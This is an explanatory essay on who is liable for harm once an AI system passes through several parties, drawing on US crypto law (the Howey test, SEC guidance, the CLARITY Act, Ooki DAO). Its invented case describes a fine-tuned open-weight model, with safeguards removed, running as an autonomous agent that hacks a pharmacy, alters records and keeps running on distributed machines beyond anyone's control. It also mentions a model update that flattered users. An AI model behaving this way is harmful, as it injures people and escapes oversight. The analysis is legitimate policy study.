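# Who is accountable for an AI system once no single party controls it

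## What control and accountability mean when many parties share an AI system

Whoever is accountable for an AI system must answer for the harm it does. When one company trains a model, runs it on its own servers and sells access to it, that company is the obvious candidate. Accountability is harder to assign once the company has published the model, outsiders have retrained it, and other people have built software on it that acts without supervision. Lawyers faced a similar problem some years ago with cryptocurrency networks, whose founders often said that nobody controlled the networks any longer.

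In an invented case, a lab trains a language model and posts it online for anyone to download. A stranger, the modifier, trains a copy further so that it no longer refuses to write software for breaking into computers, and posts the new version under a pseudonym. A volunteer has written a free program that lets such a model use a web browser and a command line. An operator, also pseudonymous, runs the modified model with this program on computers rented from a hosting company, and tells the resulting agent to earn money by finding security flaws and collecting the rewards that companies pay for reports of them. The agent breaks into a pharmacy's system and overwrites some prescription records. A customer takes the wrong dose and spends a week in hospital.

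The customer could pursue the lab, the modifier, the volunteer, the operator or the hosting company, although none of them told the agent to break into the pharmacy.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the numbers inside that function, called weights, and anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. Most leading labs keep their weights private and let customers send requests over the internet. The lab in the example instead released an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

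Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, and it produces a fine-tuned derivative. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) points out that a person can do it on a single graphics card, without any cloud company knowing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. People who modify models can also cause harm unintentionally. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of someone who improves a model's abilities for a legitimate purpose when the same abilities also serve a harmful one.

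A model alone only produces output. To act, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies instructions, memory, tools and limits. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call and when it may stop. It also carries out each step the model proposes and returns the result, so that the model can propose the next one. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's coding product as a commercial example, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model. An autonomous agent is a model and a harness working together without a person approving each step.

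The difference matters when assigning blame. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares asking a model to draft an email, which the user reads before sending, with telling an agent to book the cheapest flight. The agent may search several airlines, enter the card details and pay before the user has looked at anything. Hu and Rong call the harness the main determinant of how a deployed agent behaves. That seems only partly right in the pharmacy case, because the agent's tendency to attack came from fine-tuning, even though the harness gave it access to the command line.

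### Tokens, smart contracts and DAOs

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in matching copies, so that no single computer can rewrite it. A token is an entry on a blockchain that people can own and trade, and its issuer is the person or group that creates it and sells it to the public. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs when somebody calls it, for example to accept deposits and pay out loans.

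Such programs can look more independent than they are. Most have an administrator or owner account with special powers, usually held by the developers or the project's community, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of thefts from the "bridges" that move assets between blockchains. Depending on the contract, whoever holds the account's administrator key can pause the program, freeze users' money or install new code. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of what an attacker could do by cracking such keys, found that among the 500 contracts with the largest balances, those exposed to this attack held about 2.5 million ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain). It estimated that about $200 billion in stablecoins and other tokenized assets depends on exposed contracts.

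Developers can also give up the key. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) quotes a US appeals court ruling that distinguished mutable smart contracts, which some party manages and can change, from immutable ones, which nobody can alter or remove. A mutable contract can be made immutable, but the change can't be reversed.

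A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that governs software or funds by the votes of token holders, an arrangement between control by a single key holder and control by nobody. In 2022 the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, described the Ooki DAO as consisting of people who voted their tokens to modify, operate and market a trading program. Anyone may use such a program, but *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (2025) stresses that those with voting rights still decide how it is configured.

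### Three meanings of "responsible"

A regulatory duty is an obligation to the state that can exist before anyone gets hurt, such as a duty to register a business or disclose test results. Civil liability is an obligation to pay the victim. Criminal guilt exposes a person to punishment, and for serious crimes it normally requires proof of what that person knew or intended. A party can have any one of these without the other two. The lab might have broken a disclosure rule without owing the customer anything, and the operator might owe damages for carelessness without having committed a crime.

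A court ruling on one of the three is therefore a poor guide to the others. In November 2024 the appeals court just quoted held that the US Treasury could not sanction the immutable contracts of Tornado Cash, a program that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* notes that the ruling largely preserved the power to prosecute the people involved.

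For the injured customer, civil liability matters most, and four doctrines do much of the work in American law.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. An article in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, explains that a company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The operator, for example, might be negligent for deploying the agent without listing the systems it must stay out of. The claimant must also show that the carelessness caused the injury. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* explains that if a lab tested its model too little and the model then hurt someone, the claimant must show that proper testing would have prevented the harm, although courts often relax the proof they require. The duty is also much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm, so the customer's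 hospital stay is easier to claim for than an emptied bank account would be.

Under product liability law, a business that sells or distributes a defective product is liable for injuries the defect causes. If a company sold the pharmacy agent as a security scanner, and the agent's design let it overwrite live records, the customer could sue over the design. Some of these rules are strict, meaning the claimant need not prove carelessness, while others are close to negligence. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, though a federal court in Florida treated chatbots as products in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2025.

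Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee acting within the scope of the job. If the operator had been a security firm's employee and had run the agent as part of the job, the firm would be liable for the operator's negligence. Some scholars want to extend the doctrine so that developers and users are liable for an AI system as if it were their employee. That would change the law, because vicarious liability requires an underlying wrong by a legal person.

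An intervening cause is a later event, often a third party's act, that comes between the defendant's conduct and the injury. Nolo's *What Are Intervening and Superseding Causes in a Personal Injury Case* describes how it can reduce or eliminate the defendant's liability. The modifier's retraining comes between the lab's release and the pharmacy in the same way. Whether it relieves the lab of liability depends largely on whether the lab could have foreseen it. Casemine's *The Doctrine of Supervening Cause* collects decisions from Alabama, Ohio and Indiana under which a foreseeable intervening act does not break the chain of causation.

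### Five kinds of control

Most of these doctrines depend on what a person could have done differently, and so on control. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) reduces the matter to two questions: how far the user controls the output, and how far the developer can foresee the uses and harms. If the answer to either is clear, courts can generally allocate responsibility. Two questions are too few for a system that several strangers have assembled, because there are at least five kinds of control over it, and different parties can hold them.

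| Control over | Model on the lab's own servers | The pharmacy case | Smart contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to release | The lab | The lab for the original; the modifier and the volunteer for their own work | Whoever puts it on the blockchain |
| Later changes | The lab | Anyone with a copy, for that copy | The key holder or a DAO vote; nobody if it is immutable |
| Stopping the system | The lab, for all users at once | The operator or the hosting company, for this agent; nobody, for the weights | The key holder or a DAO vote; nobody if it is immutable |
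| How people use it | The customer, within limits the lab can enforce | The operator, within limits the operator can remove | Each user, within the code |
| The income | The lab, from fees | The operator, from the rewards | Whomever the code pays, such as the issuer or token holders |

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show how much a developer's control depends on the way it releases a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

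A lab that releases its weights also gives up control over how the model is used. A lab that keeps its weights can watch for suspicious requests, check a customer's age or profession, and suspend an account. Ramakrishnan calls these measures decidedly imperfect but still a substantial protection. A lab can publish a filter alongside open weights, but any user can switch it off. The lab in the example had complete control over whether to release the weights, and it gave up nearly all its other powers by releasing them.

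Income is easy to overlook because the person who profits from a system may be unable to change it. It matters partly because people have long stopped activities by cutting off their money. Hu and Rong observe that this doesn't work when an agent earns enough to pay for its own computing.

Being close to an accident is a poor guide to any of the five. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* uses researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for an automated system they had little practical control over. The volunteer is at some risk of this, since theirs may be the only real name on the harness.

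### The accountability gap and the incapacitation gap

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes accountability as what makes the use of authority attributable, reviewable and consequential for whoever used it. An AI agent is not currently accountable in this sense. Its developer may retrain it after an accident, but retraining is engineering feedback and does not hold anyone accountable. The accountable parties therefore have to be people or firms.

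Drawing on a six-layer analysis of decentralized AI, Hu and Rong describe two ways accountability can fail. In an accountability gap, nobody can identify a person or firm to hold responsible for the system. In an incapacitation gap, the authorities can identify and punish someone, but doing so neither changes nor stops the system.

Either can occur without the other. Suppose a court has found the lab, the volunteer and the hosting company not liable, and the police cannot trace the modifier or the operator. The customer has nobody left to pursue, which is an accountability gap. But the agent is easy to stop, because it runs on one company's computers, which the company can switch off the day a judge orders it.

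Suppose instead that the operator used a real name and, before the break-in, moved the agent onto a network of machines belonging to strangers in many countries. The agent pays its own costs from a cryptocurrency wallet whose keys the operator does not have. The police arrest the operator, who confesses and offers to help, but the agent continues down its list of targets. The customer can sue the operator, but the arrest does not protect the next pharmacy. Something close to this happened with Tornado Cash. Its co-founder Alexey Pertsev received a prison sentence of more than five years in 2024, and the program went on processing transactions.

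An accountability gap can arise without advanced technology. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions an owner who dies while the agent keeps running, and another who hides behind anonymous shell companies. A legal rule can also contribute to the gap, even when an operator is anonymous. The lab can be identified, so the untraceable operator leaves the customer without recourse only if the law has already released the lab from liability.

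The incapacitation gap depends on what counts as the system. Switching off the rented computers stops one agent, but the modifier's derivative remains on the internet, and anyone can use it to start another. The running agent endangers the pharmacy today, but a regulator thinking about next year has to worry about the weights.

Hu and Rong hold that either gap is enough to defeat governance that works by addressing rules to people. This claim is too strong for civil liability, because an operator with money can compensate the customer whether or not the agent stops. It may also be somewhat too strong for regulation. By their own account, sanctions sharply reduced transaction volume on Tornado Cash because other businesses complied, even though the code remained in place.

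Even when a court can identify everyone involved, it can be hard to divide the damages among them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a business that builds an agent on an open model in the cloud, and raises the question of who should pay when that agent harms another company. Yao points out that courts have long had tools for such cases. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the wrongdoers, while under comparative fault each pays according to its share of the blame. But Yao thinks courts lack a principled way to work out those shares when the harm emerges over many steps by people and software.

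### Why crypto law is a place to look for tests

A decentralization test is a legal rule under which a duty ends, or never arises, because no person or group is in control. Crypto founders had reason to want such a rule, since it would let them escape duties by giving up control. In August 2021, the company bZeroX transferred control of its trading program to the group that became the Ooki DAO. According to the CFTC, which brought a case the following year, bZeroX's founders told their community that this would make the operation "enforcement-proof". Supporters of the DAO argued in court that it was a technology and not an entity anyone could sue. Greenberg Traurig's *In Decentralized Finance DAOs Are People Too* reports that Judge William Orrick rejected the argument.

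Securities lawyers also argued over the Howey test, which US courts use to decide whether a sale is an investment contract, and over whether a token can fall outside it once buyers no longer depend on the issuer's efforts. The Tornado Cash litigation depended heavily on whether anyone could still change the code. Judges and regulators have therefore already had to decide in writing, for real systems, what counts as giving up control and whether doing so also ends the duties that came with it. The same questions apply to the lab that published its weights.

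## The US securities tests for when a token's issuer stops being responsible

Under American securities law, a token's issuer may have a duty to inform investors, which it might end by giving up control. Anyone who sells securities (shares, bonds and similar investments) to the public must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish the facts a buyer would want, unless an exemption applies. The people running a business know those facts best, so an issuer that no longer runs the business can argue it has nothing left to disclose.

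### The Howey test

The securities statutes list familiar investments such as stocks and notes, along with a catch-all, the "investment contract", which they don't define. The Supreme Court defined it in 1946, in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* The Howey company sold small parcels of a citrus grove together with service contracts that gave the company the exclusive right to manage the land and gave the buyers a share of the profits. According to the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), selling the whole grove to one active owner might have been an ordinary land sale. Because the company split the grove and managed all the parcels itself, the buyers depended on it for their profits.

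Under the Howey test, an investment contract is any arrangement in which a person invests money in a common enterprise and reasonably expects profits from the efforts of others. Courts have since found investment contracts in sales of beavers, chinchillas and receipts for warehoused whisky. In each case, the security was the scheme for selling the goods rather than the goods themselves. By the same reasoning, a lawyer can argue that a token is not itself a security even though its issuer sold it as part of an investment contract.

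Most arguments about control concern the "efforts of others". In *How We Howey*, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2019) explained that courts no longer require the profit to come solely from other people's work. They ask whether those people make what a federal appeals court in 1973 called the "essential managerial efforts", those that decide whether the enterprise succeeds or fails. Clerical and technical work doesn't count, even if the scheme would collapse without it. A company that promises to build a payment network and find customers for it is making managerial efforts, but a contractor who keeps the finished network's servers running probably isn't. The test also doesn't cover people who buy something to use it, such as a museum membership.

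The SEC first applied Howey to tokens in July 2017, in a report on a fund called The DAO. Holders of its tokens could vote on which projects to finance. The SEC found that the right to vote alone did not give them control, because they still depended on the founders and on "curators" the founders had chosen, who decided which proposals reached a vote.

A grove buyer depended on the Howey company for as long as the service contract ran. Tokens are a harder case because they can keep trading for years after the founders leave, and the 1946 Howey decision gives no rule for when the buyers' dependence ends.

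### Hinman's argument for a "sufficiently decentralized" network

In a speech on 14 June 2018, William Hinman, who directed the SEC division that oversees companies' disclosures, asked whether an asset first sold in a securities offering could later be sold in a sale that was not a securities offering (IAS Plus, *Digital Asset Transactions*, 2018). He answered that it could. National Law Review's *SEC Director William Hinman* summarizes his advice as asking "primarily" whether the token's network is "sufficiently decentralized". He made an exception for tokens that give their holder a financial interest in an enterprise, which would remain securities, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Latham & Watkins Discusses SEC Official's Analysis of Digital Assets as Securities* (2018).

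The law firm Davis Polk sets out the theory behind the speech in three steps. The first is that buyers in a sufficiently decentralized network no longer reasonably expect any particular person or group to carry out the essential managerial work. Under Howey, without that expectation there are no "efforts of others" and so no investment contract.

A founder may know that the software is late, that the money is running out or that the chief engineer has resigned, and mandatory disclosure gives buyers the same information. Once the network's success no longer depends on the founder's work, this private knowledge affects the token's price less, and the gap between what insiders and buyers know (information asymmetry) shrinks.

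Somebody has to write the securities disclosures and answer for their accuracy. As a network becomes more decentralized, an issuer or promoter who could do that becomes harder to identify. Bitcoin's creator, for example, used a pseudonym and disappeared from public view years ago.

These steps aren't equally good reasons to end the duty. If buyers rely on nobody, the duty ends as a matter of law, and the shrinking information gap suggests that buyers lose little when it does. The difficulty of finding an issuer shows only that nobody can perform the duty. Suppose anonymous developers still hold a tenth of a network's tokens and know of a serious flaw in its code. Nobody can make them file a report, but buyers need the information as much as ever. If the lack of an identifiable issuer were enough to end the duty, developers could avoid it by staying anonymous.

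Hinman applied the theory to Bitcoin and Ether, and said neither had a central third party whose efforts were a key factor in the enterprise. According to JD Supra, a website that publishes lawyers' commentary, he thought disclosure rules would add little for people buying either currency in 2018 but still protected buyers in systems that rely on "central actors". His conclusion covered sales taking place in 2018. He set aside the original sale of Ether, which had paid for building the network, and left open whether it had broken the law.

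The speech was not binding as SEC policy or law, as the National Law Review noted at the time, but issuers and their lawyers had little else to base their plans on.

### The 2019 framework and the trouble with the word

On 3 April 2019 the SEC's staff published the *Framework for "Investment Contract" Analysis of Digital Assets*. It uses the term "Active Participant" for any promoter, sponsor or other party whose essential managerial efforts buyers expect. Signs of such a party include that it is still developing the network, performs tasks that a dispersed community of users would otherwise perform, supports the token's price by limiting supply, or has the main say over who maintains the ledger. The framework also lists considerations for reassessing a token that had once been a security.

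Peirce objected that the staff had turned Howey's four factors into 38 considerations, many with sub-points. She compared the result to a Jackson Pollock painting, with factors splashed across the canvas and no clear message. The vagueness had begun with Hinman's speech. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Director Hinman’s Remarks Confirm that Ether and Bitcoin Are Not Securities* (2018) noted that he gave no specific criteria for deciding whether an asset is decentralized. A founder could give away tokens, publish code and hand over keys for years without learning whether the network was decentralized enough.

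In *Deconstructing "Decentralization"* (2019), the legal scholar Angela Walch argued that lawmakers should not base legal decisions on the word "decentralization" at all, even with better criteria. She said that people use "decentralized" to describe how computers are arranged and then draw conclusions about who has power. A network can run on ten thousand machines while a few developers decide what software those machines run. She called this a veil of decentralization, comparing it to the corporate veil that shields shareholders from a company's debts.

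In one of her examples, a few Bitcoin developers learned in September 2018 of a bug that could have let someone create bitcoins out of nothing. They released a fix and publicly described it as a repair for a less serious problem. Two days later, after many of the network's participants had upgraded, they disclosed the full bug. This was probably the responsible approach, since announcing it earlier would have shown thieves what to try. But Hinman had treated Bitcoin as a clear case of a network with nobody in charge, and here a small group with private information made a decision on which the currency's value depended.

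The developers' power is limited because nobody has to install a patch. Bitcoin's users have resisted changes that large companies wanted, and in 2017 the backers of one such change called it off. But the developers may still have had power during the emergency, and a legal test that classifies networks as either decentralized or centralized can't account for a group whose power varies with the circumstances.

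Networks can also become more centralized after passing a test. In June 2014 one mining pool, a group of Bitcoin participants who combine their computing power, briefly held more than half of the power that secures the ledger, enough in principle to block other people's transactions. Its share fell after some members left. If the duty to disclose had depended on decentralization, Bitcoin's legal status might have changed and changed back within weeks because of choices made by people who weren't issuers. Under Hinman's theory, it is unclear who would owe the disclosures in such a period.

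The House of Representatives tried to define control precisely enough to measure it in the CLARITY Act. In 2026, the SEC largely moved to a question other than control.

### March 2026: from decentralization to promises

On 17 March 2026 the SEC issued a formal interpretation of how Howey applies to crypto, and the CFTC joined it with guidance that it would administer its own statute consistently with that interpretation. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Interpretive Release on Crypto Assets Superseding 2019 Staff Framework* records that the release withdrew the staff's 2019 guide. The interpretation sets out how the SEC will apply Howey, including when deciding whom to sue, but it does not replace the test, which still binds the agency.

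The SEC now treats most tokens as not being securities themselves. A token becomes "subject to" an investment contract when the issuer persuades people to invest by promising essential managerial efforts from which they would reasonably expect a profit. The promise has to come from the issuer or someone the issuer has authorized, so a stranger's forecast on social media creates no duty for the issuer. The promise must also reach buyers before or during the sale, because a later announcement can't turn a completed sale into a securities offering.

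Under the SEC and CFTC release, a business plan with milestones, a timeline, named staff and funding, plus an explanation of how token holders will profit, probably creates an investment contract, while vague talk with no workable plan probably doesn't. The release encourages issuers to describe their plans clearly and in detail, but it also gives them an incentive to stay vague, because an issuer that provides detail is more likely to take on legal duties.

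The investment contract ends when buyers can no longer reasonably expect the issuer to make the efforts it promised. The release calls this "separation," which can happen in two main ways.

An investment contract can end when the issuer fulfils its promises. Suppose a company sells a token while promising to launch a network, add a lending feature and publish all the code. The contract ends once the company has done these things and told the public. The company may keep fixing bugs, as long as this work doesn't amount to essential managerial effort. If it later sells more tokens based on a new promise, a new investment contract begins.

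An issuer's continuing duties can end when it breaks its promises as well as when it keeps them. If the company runs out of money and announces, widely and unambiguously, that it is abandoning the project, nobody can reasonably expect profits from its future work. A long enough silence can have the same effect if investors can see that the company has done nothing and has given no sign that it still intends to. Ending the duties in these cases follows from Howey, but holders may lose the protection of the disclosure rules while they are trying to find out what went wrong. The SEC limits the damage by preserving liability for past conduct. An issuer that sold the tokens without registration or an exemption has still broken the law, and one that misled buyers can still face a fraud claim.

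The new approach and Hinman's theory can give opposite results for the same network. A company that has kept every promise may still hold an administrator key that lets it rewrite the code, but the key doesn't matter under the promises test. A token may also remain subject to an investment contract even though thousands of unrelated people run its network, because the founding company has promised a major upgrade and hasn't delivered it.

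Decentralization can itself be one of the issuer's promises. The SEC says in a footnote that this promise is judged by how the issuer defined the word, "not a general market conception". An issuer that promised decentralization and defined it as a network of at least 100 computers would apparently have kept its promise once the hundredth computer joined, even if it owned 60 of them. A definition that misled buyers could still lead to a fraud claim.

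### Where control survives in the interpretation

The SEC's definition of a "digital commodity" still depends partly on control. The SEC places Bitcoin, Ether and 16 other named tokens in this category. A digital commodity gets its value from the operation of a "functional" crypto system and from supply and demand. One footnote defines "functional" to mean only that people can use the token on the system as its programming provides. The main text adds that a functional system has no "central party" that oversees participation or distributes rewards to users. A central party is a person or group with "operational, economic, or voting control" of the system.

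The release defines a system as "decentralized" if it operates autonomously and no person or group has any of the same three kinds of control. A digital commodity can belong to such a system, but its definition doesn't require it to. The SEC seems to have dropped decentralization as a general requirement while keeping a narrower version of it for particular activities.

Under the narrower version, a company that decides who may run the network's computers and pays the operators at its discretion is clearly a central party of the excluded kind. A foundation that holds 40 percent of the votes on software upgrades but lets the code determine participation and rewards is harder to classify. It may well have voting control, especially if few others vote. Whether it "oversees participation" depends on whether the power to change the rules counts as overseeing the people who follow them. The release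 doesn't define control, and Davis Polk suggests that the SEC may look to the broad definition used elsewhere in securities law.

Davis Polk also doubts that market participants can apply the promises test with confidence. They would have to collect every promise that an issuer, its affiliates and its agents ever conveyed to buyers, decide which ones created a reasonable expectation of profit, and work out whether each has been kept or abandoned. About 10,000 tokens already existed when the SEC published the interpretation, and their issuers had made their promises without knowing how the agency would read them. In the firm's example, a foundation regularly publishes roadmaps for a network, and each new roadmap might be a new promise of managerial effort or only a description of what other developers hope to do. An exchange that lists the token needs to know which, because trades in a token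 that is still subject to an investment contract are securities transactions.

In 2022 a federal court found that the issuer of LBRY Credits, a token for a video-sharing network, had sold it in unregistered securities offerings. In its 2026 release, the SEC named the token as a digital commodity. These positions are compatible because the court judged the company's sales, while the SEC classified the token as it stood four years later.

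### The safe harbor in Regulation Crypto Assets

On 18 August 2026 the SEC proposed to turn part of the interpretation into a rule. *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) would create two exemptions from registration, one for offerings of up to $5 million over four years and another for up to $75 million in any 12 months. Issuers would still have to give buyers certain information. The proposal also includes a safe harbor for issuers that want to establish that their investment contracts have ended. It would protect any issuer that meets its conditions.

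Under the proposed Rule 400, the issuer must have completed or permanently stopped all the essential managerial efforts it promised. It must also not be making, or intend to make, new promises of that kind. The issuer then files a public document called Form TR, in which it identifies itself and the token, certifies that the conditions hold, and gives an analysis clear enough for a reasonable investor to follow. From that point, the SEC would treat the registration and reporting rules as no longer applying.

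The form has no question about control, so an issuer could apparently file it while keeping an administrator key or a third of the votes, provided that its promised work was over. The issuer must still give its name and contact details. Hinman had treated the lack of an identifiable issuer as part of the case for ending the duty, but the safe harbor is available only to issuers that identify themselves. This makes the rule more useful for accountability than his speech was.

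The protection would be limited. The SEC could still dispute a certification, and an issuer that made an honest factual mistake would still lose the safe harbor. The rule would govern only the SEC's administration of the law, so a buyer could still argue in court that the token remained subject to an investment contract. Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026) adds that the states would lose much of their power to require registration but keep their power to pursue fraud.

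Issuers also have reason to hesitate because filing the form may look like an admission that the token was once subject to an investment contract and that the filer was its issuer. The SEC acknowledged this concern and asked for suggestions. It also asked whether a more objective standard should replace the test of completed or abandoned efforts, and whether the safe harbor should cover only issuers that have kept their promises. That limit would remove the odd result that an issuer can certify its own failure, but it would leave failed projects without a clear end date for their reporting duties.

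Davis Polk objects that the safe harbor covers the definitions of "security" in two statutes but not the nearly identical definitions in the laws on investment companies and investment advisers. A foundation holding a large reserve of tokens might therefore satisfy Rule 400 and still worry that it has to register as an investment company.

Buyers have less to gain. The SEC notes that people who learn from a Form TR that federal protections no longer apply could seek contractual protection from whoever sells them the token. An investment fund negotiating a large purchase could realistically do this, but someone buying $200 of tokens through an exchange doesn't know who the seller is and can't negotiate.

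The rule is still a proposal. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026) notes that nothing takes effect until the SEC votes to adopt a final rule. Comments were due on 20 October 2026, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026).

### The CLARITY Act's attempt to measure control

A later SEC could rewrite an interpretation or repeal a rule, so the crypto industry has pressed for a statute. The House passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act on 17 July 2025 by 294 votes to 134, with 78 Democrats in favor, according to COIN360, a crypto data and news site.

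The central test in the House text is control. It defines a "mature blockchain system" as one that, together with its token, is "not controlled by any person or group of persons under common control". The issuer or certain others can certify to the SEC that a system is mature, and the SEC has a limited time to object. Once the system is mature, the issuer can stop filing regular reports with the SEC, and insiders face fewer restrictions on selling their tokens.

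The bill breaks the general definition into conditions that a certifier can check. The token's value must come substantially from use of the system, and the system must already work. Its code must be open source, and it must run on rules written into that code. Nobody may have special permission to change how it works. No person or group under common control may have the power to direct 20 percent or more of the voting power, and the issuer and the people connected with it must together own less than 20 percent of the tokens.

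The word "together" matters because it means that separate holdings are combined. Suppose a foundation has issued one billion tokens. It keeps 110 million of them, and the founder, who runs the foundation, owns 120 million.

| Holder | Tokens | Share of supply | Below 20 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 120 million | 12% | Yes |
| Foundation | 110 million | 11% | Yes |
| Both, counted together | 230 million | 23% | No |

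The founder's and the foundation's holdings would each pass alone, but the bill combines them because the foundation is the issuer and the founder controls it. Together they hold 230 million tokens, so the system fails the ownership test. It also fails the voting test if each token carries one vote, since the founder can direct all 230 million. To pass, the pair would have to transfer more than 30 million tokens to unconnected people, or the network would have to create more than 150 million new tokens for outsiders, which would bring the pair's share below 20 percent of the larger supply. Moving tokens from the founder to the foundation would not change their combined share.

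Adding up connected holdings prevents people from evading the threshold by splitting tokens among separate names, which answers part of Walch's complaint. The threshold is a weaker guide to who wins votes. If holders of only 200 million tokens take part in a typical vote, the founder's 120 million tokens, 12 percent of the supply, make up 60 percent of the votes cast. Even if the founder left the foundation and the foundation gave away all its tokens, the founder would still decide every ordinary proposal at that turnout. The bill's separate ban on unilateral authority might apply to such a founder, but a certifier could reply that other holders are free to vote.

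The House text treats DAOs more leniently. Under its definition of a "decentralized governance system", participants count as separate from one another and from the system itself, unless they are under common control or have agreed to act in concert. Ten unconnected voters with 6 percent each could together pass any proposal, but voting the same way would not make them a 60 percent group. Without this rule almost no DAO could qualify, since every successful vote would reveal a controlling majority. But the rule also allows a body to have the power to change the whole program without anyone being in control under the statute. A secret agreement among pseudonymous voters would be difficult to prove.

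The Senate Banking Committee's drafts of 2025 and January 2026 dropped the mature blockchain system and attached the disclosure duty to an "ancillary asset", a token whose value depends on the entrepreneurial or managerial efforts of the person who originated it. The duty ends when those efforts have stopped or become nominal. This test is closer to Howey and to the SEC's interpretation than to the House's percentages. The duty would continue if the founder with 12 percent kept doing the work on which the tokens' value depends, but owning the tokens would not be enough to extend it.

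The January draft's rules for crypto trading programs again depend on control. A program does not count as decentralized if one person, or a group acting together, can control or materially alter how it works, whether or not anybody has promised to use that power. The bill's separate protections for software developers came to prominence through the prosecutions over Tornado Cash.

The committee advanced the bill by 15 votes to 9 on 14 May 2026, but it has gone no further. On 15 September, a Senate motion to end debate on taking up the bill failed by 49 votes to 50, according to Stablecoin Insider's *Thune Files Cloture on CLARITY Act, Setting Up September 15 Vote* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes and would not itself have passed the bill (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, *Cloture Filed on Clarity Act Motion to Proceed*, 2026).

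We can learn little about the control tests from the bill's defeat. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes an argument mainly about how strict regulation should be. Supporters wanted rules that would not change with each president. Opponents thought the bill too lenient, and critics objected to giving most of the oversight to the CFTC, a much smaller agency than the SEC. Senators also had not settled a dispute over rewards paid to holders of stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value.

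The bill had still not passed by mid-November. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis argues the text closes a loophole Democrats had complained about. If the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress begins in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill and start over.

### The duty these tests switch off

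These tests all determine whether an issuer must keep informing investors. Suppose a company sells tokens to finance a network of home battery chargers. It builds the chargers, keeps all its promises and files a truthful Form TR under the proposed rule. If a charger overheats the following winter and burns down the house next door, the tests don't determine whether the company is liable.

Hinman's reasons for ending the duty don't apply to the neighbor, who never bought a token or relied on the company's efforts for a profit. A better report to investors would not have prevented the fire. In a claim for negligence or a defective product, a court would ask how the company designed and tested the charger, and whether its choices caused the damage. The filing would not be a defense, because it concerns promises to token buyers. It might help the neighbor by showing when the company stopped maintaining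 the network.

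## Ooki DAO: a court holds a leaderless organization liable

In the Ooki DAO case, a company's founders also gave up control, handing their business to its token holders, and a federal court had to decide whether there was still anybody to sue. But this case concerned the duties of whoever runs a trading business, which don't depend on promises to investors.

### From company to DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX LLC. From June 2019, the company ran the bZx Protocol, a set of smart contracts for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. A trader who expected ether to rise against DAI, a token pegged to the dollar, deposited some ether as collateral. A smart contract then borrowed DAI from a pool that other users had funded, exchanged it for more ether and locked that ether up. A trader with a "5x" position gained five times whatever ether gained. If the price fell,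 the contract kept enough of the collateral to cover the loss.

Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a business can offer leveraged trades like these to ordinary customers only on a registered exchange. A firm that takes customers' orders and money must also register and check customers' identities. bZeroX did none of this. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, bZeroX's website advertised the lack of identity checks, and the company reported collecting about $550,000 in fees by August 2021.

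The founders held the protocol's administrator keys. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) describes two incidents in February 2020 in which anonymous users manipulated the protocol and customers lost money. bZeroX used its keys to pause trading and fix the code. It couldn't identify the users responsible, because it had never asked its customers who they were.

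On 23 August 2021 bZeroX transferred the protocol and the keys to the DAO. Kistner had told users on a public call that when regulators demanded compliance there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". He called the result "future-proof", while the CFTC described the plan as "enforcement-proof".

The business barely changed. Traders used the same contracts and paid the same kinds of fees, which now went into a treasury. Still nobody checked their identities. Token holders discussed proposals in an online forum, tested support with a non-binding "snapshot" vote and then held a binding vote on the blockchain. The day after the handover, Bean and Kistner proposed a budget for marketing, development and legal costs, and the holders approved it in September. In December the holders voted to compensate people who had lost money in a November theft and to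 rename the organization Ooki DAO.

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC announced a $250,000 settlement with bZeroX and its founders, and sued the DAO.

### Delivering a lawsuit through a chat box

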